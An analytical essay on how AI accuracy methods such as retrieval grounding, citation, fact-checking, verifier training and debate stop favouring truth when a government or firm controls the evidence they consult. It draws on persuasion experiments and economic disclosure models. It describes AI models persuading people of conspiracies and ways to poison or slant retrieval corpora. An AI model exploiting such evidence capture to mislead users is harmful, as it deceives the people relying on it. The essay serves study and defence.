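# When the evidence is controlled: how truth-favouring AI methods come to serve whoever holds the sources

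## What makes a method favour the truth?

A method of persuading people, checking claims or training an AI system is asymmetric if it works better for true claims than for false ones, and symmetric if it works equally well for both. Developers rely on several supposedly asymmetric methods to keep language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) accurate. They have a model answer from documents, make it cite its sources, check its claims against reference material, reward it for answers that pass a test, or have two models argue before a judge. Each method depends on some body of evidence to determine what is true, so a government or firm that controls the evidence can make the method reproduce its position, even if that position is false.

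### Weapons that serve any side

The vocabulary is older than the AI methods and comes from an argument about politics in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in March 2017. He was answering two writers who had lost hope of persuading people with facts. Tim Harford had proposed engaging documentaries instead, and Nathan Robinson had proposed rhetoric and emotional appeal.

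Alexander replied that the other side can do the same. A health agency can film the story of a smoker who got lung cancer. A tobacco company can film the story of a man who got cancer from asbestos and was then saved by tobacco-funded research. If both sides had good film-makers, he expected the two films to be equally convincing regardless of the facts. The same goes for rhetoric, which worked for Martin Luther King and for Hitler, and for violence, since a punch does the same damage whoever throws it. A side that relies on such weapons should win about half the time, by luck.

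He argues that logical debate is different because people who are right can present stronger evidence and cite more experts. He says that logic, done properly, "can only prove things that are true".

He thought this advantage depends on circumstances. It holds in "ideal conditions (which may or may not ever happen in real life)", where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise. His minimum requirements for a productive debate were two people with opposing views who address each other, have both chosen to be there, respect each other, have no audience to play to, and stick to one subject. By that standard, he thought, the United States had essentially no debate during the 2016 election.

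Alexander notes that violence sometimes looks asymmetric too, because antifascists outnumber fascists and would probably beat them in a fight. But they outnumber fascists because people had earlier rejected fascism on the merits. The advantage came from persuasion, and Alexander thought that violence, if anything, reduces it by rewarding the ruthless. An AI method can likewise have a real record of favouring the right side that is due entirely to something else.

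### Asymmetries that point the wrong way

Two years later, in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Alexander was less sure about reason. He granted that unlimited time, intelligence and evidence would lead people to the truth, but denied that every additional bit of effort brings them closer. He used his own views on the minimum wage as an example. At fifteen he thought it obviously helped the poor. At twenty, with some introductory economics, he thought it obviously hurt them. At twenty-five he had read a couple of studies and changed his mind again, and at thirty he knew of large reviews and surveys of economists on both sides and was hopelessly confused. If the easy arguments on a question mostly lean one way and the hard arguments lean the other, an honest student will switch sides several times, and may spend years further from the truth than when he started. Alexander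 called such questions epistemic traps.

A whole society can fall into the same trap in public debate. Alexander favoured paying American legislators and cabinet secretaries $1 million a year. He estimated this would cost about $2 per person in tax, and argued that slightly better decisions about trillions of dollars would repay it many times over. He expected to lose that argument on Twitter or daytime television, because his case takes a paragraph to explain and an opponent can reply in one sentence that he wants to enrich millionaires while poor mothers are starving.

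A reader may well disagree with him about salaries, but the mechanism does not depend on whether he is right about them. A channel with room only for short arguments favours the side whose arguments are short, and more debate through that channel does not help.

Davis Kingsley made a broader objection the same week. LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, credits him in its reference page *Asymmetric Weapons* with warning that a strategy can also be asymmetric in favour of "the bad guys". Methods can favour things other than truth. Violence favours the strong, shouting favours the loud, television advertising favours the rich, and long procedures favour people with spare time. People who benefit from one of these methods have a reason to use it to settle disputes, and may do so without intending to avoid the truth.

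A method that consults documents gives an advantage to whoever supplies them. As long as the suppliers are honest and well informed, the method can favour both them and the truth, so the two advantages can be hard to tell apart for a long time.

Institutions raise the same difficulty. *Asymmetric institution*, an undated page on a personal wiki, lists science, betting and Wikipedia's rules on reliable sources among the institutions that give influence selectively. Science gives standing to researchers whose hypotheses other people can replicate, while most pet theories gain no influence. The page concedes that such institutions can be corrupted.

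### Asymmetric persuasion by AI

Lukas Finnveden applied the idea to AI in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI could improve the way a society forms its beliefs. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Finnveden used the term "asymmetric persuasion" to compare how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades people of anything. He wanted the first to be high relative to the second. A model that only becomes more persuasive in general makes no progress on this measure. Later sections use a related measure called truth advantage, which is the gap between how often a method accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones.

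Finnveden also saw why developers might not develop truth-favouring methods by default. It is easier to measure whether a model has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true, so a developer who improves whatever is easy to measure will get a more persuasive model. He hoped that scalable oversight, which is research on ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves, would help. For example, a model might break its argument into small steps and let a person spot-check some of them. People could then be more sceptical of anything that lacks such support.

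Early measurements were encouraging. Finnveden pointed to a test called Web of Lies, which measures how far a model can shift people's beliefs towards true or false claims. Models at the time were better at shifting beliefs towards true claims. Google's technical report on one of its open models, *Gemma 2* (2024), found the same in a sample of 100 people.

Later work is much less encouraging. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 with paid human persuaders. Both models were better than the humans at steering people to wrong answers. Whether a model was also better at steering people to correct answers depended on the model.

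*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, by the researchers' own fact-check, so the model arguing against was usually arguing for the truth. With a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards, produced much the same pattern.

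Costello and colleagues found that the truth had no consistent advantage in changing average belief, though it had some other advantages. In the first experiment, arguing against the theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved 7% that far. In the fourth, participants changed what they said they would post in public far more after hearing the case against the theory than after hearing the case for it.

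Then they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The case against the conspiracies stayed about as persuasive as before, at 11.0 points, but the case in favour dropped to 4.6 points. The format of the conversation was the same and the participants had no new way to check anything, so the difference came from the model, which now had to sort its arguments by what it had learned to be true. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy, it failed to do so, and it often ended up arguing against the conspiracy as it laid out the facts. A model that had learned the conspiracy as fact would presumably have followed the same instruction by arguing for it. Even with the instruction, the model could still mislead people somewhat by choosing and arranging true statements.

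*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also found only limited signs of a truth advantage. This advantage appeared when people were already very confident of their own answer, but not when the assistant stated an answer without discussing it.

Given these results, it seems unlikely that conversation with an AI favours the truth unless someone designs it to. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that building strong tools for this purpose will eventually be easier than getting people to trust the right tools and keeping the tools truth-favouring in fields where truth is hard to verify.

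### Five methods and what they consult

Grounding means making a model answer from retrieved documents instead of from its trained memory alone. The operator assembles a collection of texts, called a corpus, and software turns it into a searchable store of passages, called a retrieval index. When a user asks a question, the system searches the index and gives the model the best-matching passages, which the model uses to compose its answer. The search covers only the documents the operator included.

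Citation adds a reference to each claim, so that a reader or another program can open the cited document and see whether it supports what the model wrote. This should make it harder for the model to invent things, because anyone can look them up.

A fact-checker, human or automatic, splits an existing text into separate claims and compares each with reference material: an archive of earlier verdicts, an encyclopaedia, official statistics, or the open web. Costello and colleagues checked their own models this way, using a search-connected model from Perplexity to rate 95,707 statements for accuracy. Their finding that the models made more false statements in one condition than in another therefore depends on what the Perplexity model found online.

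Training against a verifier happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The model produces many answers to a question, and a verifier scores them as right or wrong. The verifier may be a program that runs code to see whether it works, a comparison with a stored answer key, a second model, or a panel of people. The score is the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method relies on the verifier and on any answer key or reference work the verifier uses.

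In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a third model, decides which side has won. Proponents of debate hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who could not have answered the question alone can still pick the right winner. The method relies on the judge's decision, which in practice depends on what the judge already believes and can look up.

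Debate comes closest to having its own test of truth, because a debater can point out a contradiction in the opponent's case without consulting any documents. But a false story can be consistent, and then the judge needs outside evidence. The other four methods depend on outside evidence from the start.

The people who use these systems can't be counted on to supply the missing test either. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students came to distrust a bad AI adviser only when somebody outside the conversation told them the right answers. Each student discussed five questions with an assistant that was either right about the first four or wrong about all four. On the fifth, the assistant argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence. Students who were told the right answer after every conversation gave in to the previously wrong assistant 21%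 of the time and to the previously right one 67% of the time. Students who were never told the answers gave in to the previously wrong assistant 48% of the time and to the previously right one 38% of the time, a difference well within chance.

All five methods are therefore like violence in Alexander's essay, in that any advantage they give the truth comes from outside the method. For grounding and citation it comes from the documents, for fact-checking from the reference material, and for training and debate from the verifier or the judge. Even Alexander's minimum conditions for a productive debate between two people included a smartphone within reach, so that they could settle simple matters of fact on Wikipedia.

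## How does control of the evidence remove the advantage?

Truth advantage (A) is a method's chance of accepting a true claim minus its chance of accepting a false one. A perfect method scores 1, and a method that tosses a coin or accepts everything scores 0. A method with a negative score is more likely to accept a false claim than a true one.

An evidence base is whatever a method consults to decide what is true, such as a retrieval index, an archive of fact-checks or a verifier. Capture occurs when a government, firm or group (the controller) takes charge of an evidence base and makes its contents follow the controller's position, whatever the facts are. The official position on a question is the answer the controller wants people to get. It can be true. A railway company wants its passengers to know when the trains leave, so its timetable will probably be right even if nobody outside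 the company can check it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose every question has two possible answers, one true and one false, and the evidence base contains one of them. A method that compares claims with the evidence base has a 0.95 probability of accepting a claim that matches it and a 0.05 probability of accepting one that does not.

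Now suppose a controller fills the base with its official positions, which are true on a share r of the questions. This share is the agreement rate. A true claim matches the base whenever the official position is true, so the method accepts a true claim with probability 0.95r + 0.05(1 − r). A false claim matches whenever the official position is false, so the method accepts a false claim with probability 0.95(1 − r) + 0.05r. Subtracting the second from the first gives

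A = 0.9(2r − 1)

| Agreement rate r | Accepts a true claim | Accepts a false claim | A | Likelihood ratio | Accuracy scored against the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 19 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.54 | about 3.3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.90 | about 0.05 | 95% |

How much a reader should learn from an acceptance depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the method accepts a true claim divided by the chance that it accepts a false one. A reader who starts out undecided should be 95% confident in an accepted claim if r is 1, and 77% confident if r is 0.8. If r is 0.5, the method is equally likely to accept true and false claims, so the reader should stay undecided. If r is 0, the reader should be 95% confident that the accepted claim is false. A reader who doesn't know about the capture will be 95% confident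 that the claim is true in every case.

The last column stays at 95% because it measures only how closely the method follows the base. A developer who takes both the test questions and the answer key from the captured base will get the same good score in every row. Only an answer key from outside that base would reveal the drop in r.

A better method does not solve this, because making a system more faithful to its documents also makes it more faithful to whoever controls them. If the method accepts matching claims with probability a and other claims with probability b, then A = (a − b)(2r − 1). The first factor describes how well the method reads the base, and the second describes the base. If a developer improves the method so that a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, A rises from 0.90 to 0.98 when r is 1 but falls from −0.90 to −0.98 when r is 0.

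In principle, someone who knew that r was 0 could reverse every answer and be right 95% of the time. But it's hard to know that r is 0 without already knowing the truth. Reversing the answers also works only when there are two possible answers, because ruling out one of ten explanations still leaves nine.

### What an average can hide

A more realistic controller tells the truth on most questions and lies only on the few that matter to it. Suppose r is 1 on 95% of the questions and 0 on the sensitive 5%. A is then 0.81 overall, compared with 0.90 for an honest base. If half the claims are true, accuracy against the facts is 90.5%, compared with 95%. Someone choosing between two products could easily attribute that difference to a slightly weaker model. On the sensitive questions, though, the method accepts false claims nineteen times as often as true ones.

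A system's correct answers also make its false ones more believable, because people who have checked it on ordinary questions will tend to trust it on others. Forethought describes a related risk called trust lock-in, in which people adopt tools they trust, wide adoption creates more trust, and a tool that doesn't deserve that trust becomes hard to displace. This could start, for example, with somebody with an agenda building what looks like a neutral aid to thinking.

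A single figure for A is therefore of little use when a controller has interests in particular subjects. The figure has to be calculated separately for each field, with the sensitive fields kept apart from the rest.

### Adding text, and choosing what counts

A controller can capture a base by inserting text, by removing text, or by changing which text ranks first or counts as authoritative.

In insertion, the controller writes documents that state its position and adds them to the corpus, or publishes them where the operator of the corpus will collect them. The number of copies can matter as much as their content. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 language models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth, which the models could not settle from their training.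 The researchers then labelled each table with a made-up source and measured how the models' choices changed.

The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Anyone who can publish a claim many times may therefore outweigh a more credible source that published the opposite once.

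The same experiment bears on authority. A careful librarian would prefer a civil registry to an anonymous account, which is sensible when the registry is honest. But the same preference can give a government an advantage in a dispute because of its name alone. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025 and were small by current standards, so newer ones may weigh sources differently.

Schuster and colleagues report that extra training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources. This should help against someone who floods a corpus from anonymous accounts, but it offers no protection against an official agency that is wrong.

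Whoever controls the order of the search results can have the same effect without changing or removing any document. They can rank an awkward report so low that no model ever reads it, and because the report is still in the index, an inspector who goes through the corpus will find nothing missing.

### Taking text out

In the worked example, suppose the controller deletes everything about the sensitive 5% of questions instead of lying about them. Neither answer then matches the base, so the method accepts each with probability 0.05, and A on those questions is 0. Deleting everything does less harm than lying, because the method rejects nearly everything on the subject. Controllers can do more damage by deleting only the evidence for one side.

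Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, gives a small example in his essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A coin is biased, with equal chances that it favours heads two to one or tails two to one. Somebody flips it ten times and reports, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky's point is that the listener can't interpret this without knowing how the speaker chose which flips to report. The arithmetic bears him out:

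- If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%.
- If the speaker picks three heads to report whenever there are at least three, it is about 59%.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it is about 6%.

Whoever controls a retrieval index can choose which documents a model is able to retrieve. Even if every document is accurate, a model that treats them as a fair sample can still come to the wrong conclusion.

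*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates this on a larger scale, modelled on the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking. A group of scientists compares two actions, one of which works slightly more often. Because the difference is small, some honest experiments favour the worse action by chance. Each round, a propagandist collects those results and passes them to policy makers, who also hear directly from some of the scientists and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

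In many of the simulations, the scientists came to agree on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the falsehood, even though nobody had faked or suppressed a result. The policy makers did better when they listened to more of the scientists. They were also rather naive, because they took the propagandist's selection of results at face value and sometimes counted the same result twice. Many systems that answer from documents are probably naive in the same way, since the documents don't show what was left out.

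De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, followed 105 antidepressant trials from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, but only 25 of the others were.

Ten of those 25 looked positive in print, because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. The articles on most of the remaining 15 made the results sound better than they were. Only four of the 77 published trials were clearly reported as finding the drug no better than a placebo. Other researchers also cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones, which made the negative ones harder to find.

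A system that answered from the journals would have found clear failure in 5% of trials, whereas the regulator's files showed negative or doubtful results in half. Antidepressants do work, as de Vries and colleagues say, but the journal articles greatly overstated how reliably trials had shown it.

### Telling capture from error and consensus

Journals that favour positive results, and researchers who want to publish in them, can skew a literature without anybody controlling it. The gaps in the antidepressant record look like the work of companies protecting their products, but de Vries and colleagues found similar gaps in research on psychotherapy, where no drug company stood to gain. Of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 13 remained unpublished, and these showed markedly weaker effects than the rest.

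Training data from the web can become unbalanced in a similar way. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) studied pages from state and public media in the English web crawls that developers use to train models. The share from government-controlled outlets rose from about 60% to 93% between 2024 and 2025, probably because independent publishers had begun to block the crawlers. No government had to do anything, but the effect on a model may be much the same as if one had deleted the independent pages.

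So a slanted evidence base doesn't prove capture, even if somebody benefits from the slant. Scholars of regulation have faced the same problem for decades. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reserve the word "capture" for cases where an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. An industry could also benefit from a rule because of a mistake or a coincidence.

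In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new railway commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted this. A government's announcement that AI should reflect its views deserves the same caution until somebody shows that the evidence base changed.

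A useful test of whether the evidence base is captured on a question is whether it would change if the facts changed and the controller's interest did not. The base is captured if it would stay the same and not captured if it would change, whether it is currently right or wrong.

The idea behind the test comes from another of Yudkowsky's essays, *The Bottom Line*. Two boxes are for sale, and one contains a diamond. The owners bid to hire a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in the winning bidder's box, then fills the space above with signs that favour that box. Because the conclusion came first, the page is evidence of who paid more and little evidence of where the diamond is. A curious inquirer lists all the signs before writing a conclusion, so different signs would have led to a different conclusion.

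The blogger dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a false claim is usually harder to argue convincingly, so a convincing case still counts for a little. It counts for less when the arguer controls the sources, because they can write supporting documents and remove opposing ones, which makes a false claim much easier to argue convincingly.

The test gives sensible results in ordinary cases. An encyclopaedia that gives the wrong date for a battle has made an honest error if its editors will correct it when someone produces the record. An editor who cuts for length or refuses anonymous sources is doing ordinary editing, as long as the same rule applies whichever side a source supports. A rule that admits only licensed newspapers is not ordinary editing if the government licenses only newspapers that agree with it.

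Scientific consensus is a harder case, because scientists can agree for bad reasons. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, distinguishes agreement that rests on knowledge from agreement that people would reach "whether the consensual view is true or not". His example of the second kind is a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it hid major disagreements about safe doses because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

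Miller proposes three signs that a consensus rests on knowledge: the people in it share standards of evidence, several different lines of evidence agree, and the group is socially diverse. He does not require unanimity. He counts the agreement that HIV causes AIDS as a genuine consensus, even though a few scientists deny it and their colleagues marginalise them. So a reference work that excludes a claim has not necessarily been captured.

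Miller also explains why a captured base should worry people even when it happens to be right. Someone who reads the time from a stopped watch may get the right answer, but would have got the same answer an hour later. Likewise, a captured base is accurate only as long as the facts suit the controller. In the worked example, if the facts change overnight, r can fall from 1 to 0 on a question without anyone editing the base.

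### Is every evidence base captured?

Someone has to decide what goes into any corpus, which sources to trust and what to show first. If making those decisions counts as capture, then every evidence base is captured, and people who call one captured are only complaining that they dislike it.

The premise is correct. Philosophers of science have largely given up the idea of value-free inquiry, and *The new demarcation problem* argues that they should now work out which influences of values are legitimate. But the test is what the contents of the evidence base depend on, not whether somebody runs it. Two bases with equally powerful managers can differ completely in that respect.

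The FDA's files are an example of curation that exposes missing evidence. A government agency runs them and decides what companies must submit. Companies have to register a trial in advance if they want to use it to win approval, so the trial goes on file before anyone knows the result. This is why researchers could count the missing antidepressant trials. De Vries and colleagues think the growing pressure to register trials publicly may have improved the journals too. All 25 trials in the sample that finished in 2004 or later were published, including nine negative ones.

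A harder version of the objection is that whoever decides whether the facts have changed will also consult an evidence base. Nobody can escape this entirely, but the test needs only some questions whose answers the controller cannot set, such as the result of a physical measurement or the outcome of a forecast. On other questions, it may be impossible to tell whether an evidence base is captured, and it is better to admit that than to guess.

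Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call regulatory capture weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. An evidence base that is wrong only on the sensitive 5% of questions is still worth consulting about the other 95%, so discarding it would be a poor remedy.

They also think people diagnose capture too often, and Yudkowsky gives a similar warning about clever arguers. Someone who dismisses every unwelcome source as captured also fails the test, because their conclusion would stay the same whatever the facts were.

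## Under what conditions does theory say that truth wins?

Economists have studied for decades how much a listener can learn from people who want to mislead them. They usually use simple games in which one side knows something, the other side has to act on it, and the informed side wants a particular action whatever the truth is. In some of these games, the listener learns everything the informed side knows. Each such result depends on a condition about the evidence, and someone who controls the evidence can often break that condition.

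### When silence counts as bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about the quality of his product and earns more commission if the buyer buys more. He can withhold data or describe it vaguely, but he can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law punishes false advertising.

Milgrom proved that a salesman who could hide his bad data will still disclose everything that matters to the buyer. Suppose products come in five equally common grades, and salesmen with grade 5 prove it. A buyer who meets a silent salesman can then infer that the grade is 4 or lower, which averages 2.5. A salesman with grade 4 would rather prove it than have the buyer assume 2.5, so he discloses too. Silence now means grade 3 or lower, so the salesman with grade 3 also discloses, and so on until only salesmen with grade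 1 have no reason to speak, and the buyer can infer their grade from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

Milgrom's own proof is more general. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never give a report that makes the product look worse than the full data would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. Since a rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, they can't be too high either.

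Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding it. This works only if the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom points out that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines what happens without that ability, using the example of a seller whose own test of the product is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who learns that the product is good says so. One who learns that it is bad stays silent, and the buyer can't distinguish this seller from one whose test was inconclusive. The more often tests are inconclusive, the less a buyer can infer from silence. Suppose half of all products are good. If one test in five is inconclusive, a buyer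 who hears nothing should put the chance of a good product at 17%. If nine in ten are inconclusive, the figure is 47%, barely below the initial 50%.

Most gaps in a retrieval index are innocent, because nobody wrote the document or the operator's software never collected it. A controller who deletes a report therefore leaves a gap that looks like the rest, and a model that treated every gap as bad news would constantly flag honest sources as suspect. Advance registration, as in the FDA's files, solves this problem for drug trials.

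Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he saw, so he isn't fooled, but he learns less than he would from the full set. A language model that answers from the ten best-matching passages in a large index has the same limit. As with Yudkowsky's coin flips, it would need to know how the passages were chosen.

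### Opponents who can correct each other

A listener who can't detect withholding may do better with a second informed party whose interests oppose the first's. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies games in which several informed parties, who can prove only some of what they say, speak in turn to an uninformed listener. It identifies when the listener can follow a rule that always leads to the full truth, even while knowing very little about the speakers' preferences and strategies. If the listener knows that those preferences conflict, surprisingly little proof is enough, because some speaker will always have a reason to correct a mistaken conclusion.

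Suppose a factory has dumped 40 tonnes of waste. The owner and the residents know this, but the regulator doesn't. The owner wants the regulator to believe a low figure and the residents want a high one. Neither can prove the exact amount, but each has photographs and delivery notes that can disprove a wrong one. The regulator accepts a figure only if the other side has had a chance to disprove it and has failed. The residents will disprove the owner's figure if it is 10 tonnes, and the owner will disprove the residents' figure if it is 80, so both sides can safely claim only the true amount.

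This is probably the most encouraging result for AI systems, since it asks so little of the listener. Debate between models relies on much the same hope. But the result needs three things that a controller can take away:

- The opponent has to be able to speak. If the index excludes the residents' website, the owner's 10 tonnes will go unanswered.
- The opponent needs some proof. If the controller removes the delivery notes from the archive, the residents can still call the owner a liar, but the regulator has no reason to believe them over him.
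- The conflict has to be real. A controller who owns two newspapers can let them quarrel about everything except the subject that matters, and a reader will take their agreement on that subject as a sign of truth.

The third is my reading of the theorem's assumption about conflict, and it may be the hardest to notice.

### Honest results from a slanted investigation

A controller can also mislead people without hiding or falsifying any result, by deciding what to investigate and how. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He must by law report the full outcome of his investigation, but he chooses the witnesses, the forensic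 tests and the questions for the experts.

The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows these rates, so when the result points to guilt, she puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts.

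| Investigation | Guilty convicted (of 30) | Innocent convicted (of 70) | Total convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

In the model, a judge who is exactly undecided convicts, but the result would barely change without this rule. If the investigation pointed to guilt for 29 innocent people instead of 30, the chance of guilt would be just over 50%, and she would convict 59 defendants instead of 60.

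The last column shows that the judge is right 70 times out of 100, the same as if she had seen no evidence. Yet the investigation does favour the truth, since it points to guilt for all of the guilty and only 43% of the innocent, a truth advantage of 0.57. A method can therefore have a clearly positive truth advantage and still be worthless to the person who relies on it, if somebody else has tuned it to that person's threshold for acting.

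The result assumes that the prosecutor can't conceal or distort what his investigation finds, and that the judge knows how he designed it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give registered drug trials as a real case that comes close to meeting these assumptions. The company still decides what to test in those trials. They also mention tobacco companies, which can limit how precise a commissioned study will be even where hiding its results would harm them.

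Suppose a ministry wants people to believe its dams are safe. It could design an inspection that passes every safe dam and many unsafe ones, then publish every result in full. An AI system that answered from these results would cite real documents and describe them correctly.

The prosecutor gains because the judge has to turn a degree of belief into a verdict. Her belief in guilt must still average the 30% she started with, so she is certain of innocence in 40% of cases and 50% sure of guilt in the other 60%. If his reward depended on her average belief instead of her verdicts, no investigation could raise it. This suggests that a controller gains less from an AI system that reports "about 50% likely" than from one that prints "confirmed", provided that readers pay attention to the number.

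### The price of silencing the press

In the models so far, control of the evidence is fixed in advance. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, ask when a government would find that control worth buying. In their model, every news outlet has found proof that the politician in office is bad. The outlets can't invent stories, but the politician can pay them to suppress the proof. If even one outlet publishes, all the voters find out and the politician loses the election.

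To suppress a scandal, a politician has to pay every outlet as if it were the only one with the news. Suppose there are five outlets and the scandal would bring in 10 units of revenue in total. If all five published, each would earn 2. But if four take bribes, the fifth can earn all 10 by publishing alone, so a bribe of 3 would not be enough to keep it silent.

Bribery also has transaction costs, such as the risk of prosecution or the need to disguise a payment as a helpful regulation. If the politician has to spend 2 units to deliver a benefit of 1, each outlet costs 20. With n outlets, a price of p for each, and a value of V to the politician from staying in office, the politician buys the press if

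n × p ≤ V

If V is 100, the politician can afford five outlets. Six would cost 120, and buying only five of the six achieves nothing, so the politician buys none and the voters learn the truth.

Bribes in Peru give a rough idea of real prices. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, kept detailed records and videotapes of his bribes. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, whose analysis Besley and Prat cite, found that he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians, and concluded that the media were the strongest check on the government.

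Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the leading newspapers, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere, and corruption was higher. Countries with concentrated newspaper ownership showed a similar pattern. As they say, the comparison can't establish the cause. A leader who stays in power longer has more time to acquire newspapers.

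The number of outlets can also be misleading. In an extension of the model, each outlet decides how much to spend on investigating. A few good outlets emerge, along with many weak ones that rarely find anything. To suppress a story, the politician has to pay only the outlets that have found it, so a hundred websites without reporters add little protection.

### What a shared index does to the price

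The outlets in Besley and Prat's model do not share a source, so what follows is an inference from it. Suppose twenty companies run chatbots that answer questions about the news, and each collects its own documents. Silencing them all at 20 units each would cost 400, far more than the 100 that staying in office is worth to the politician. If all twenty instead license the same retrieval index, the politician needs only the index operator to drop the story. The scandal is still worth 10 units of revenue however many companies share it, so by the model's logic silencing the operator should cost about 20, the price of silencing a single newspaper.

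In practice the operator might ask for much more, since it serves customers on many subjects and would risk all that business if the deal came out. A single chatbot with its own source could also reveal what was suppressed. But a shared index also helps the politician keep the deal secret. To silence twenty newspapers, the politician has to involve twenty editors, any of whom could talk. The companies that license the index may never know that anything is missing.

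The price may even fall to almost nothing, because a government can order a domestic operator to remove a document, and anyone can publish pages for a public corpus to collect without bribing its operator. A count of independent outlets should therefore probably be a count of the separate collections that could hold an awkward document, with twenty chatbots that share one index counted as a single outlet.

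### What the models leave out

The biggest omission is an audience that doesn't know somebody controls the evidence. Kamenica (2019) reviews the work that followed the prosecutor example and says that it focuses on decision makers who understand how the information is generated. The judge convicts 60 people out of 100 even though she knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation. If she wrongly believed that his investigation always revealed the truth, he could design one that pointed to guilt every time, and she would convict all 100.

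Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication would let the prosecutor win convictions in more than 60 percent of cases, but they assume a judge who reasons correctly about where the evidence came from. Most people who use a chatbot don't know which index it searches, let alone who decides what goes into it.

These models also assume that nobody can fabricate evidence. Milgrom's salesman can't misreport his data, and Besley and Prat's newspapers can't invent a scandal. The economist Mezzetti gives the example of scientists at a biotechnology firm, who may keep their results to themselves but can't publish research they haven't done. This assumption is reasonable for a laboratory with outside inspectors but poor for text on the web, where anybody can write up a study that never took place.

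*Dueling Experts* allows fabrication. Two opposed experts appear before a judge who sometimes mistakes real evidence for fabricated evidence and vice versa. Each expert presents real evidence if it supports their side and fabricates evidence if it doesn't, so the two always contradict each other. With both experts present, the judge always receives the real evidence, and the remaining danger is that the judge won't recognise it. If a controller can exclude one expert, the judge may see only the fabrication.

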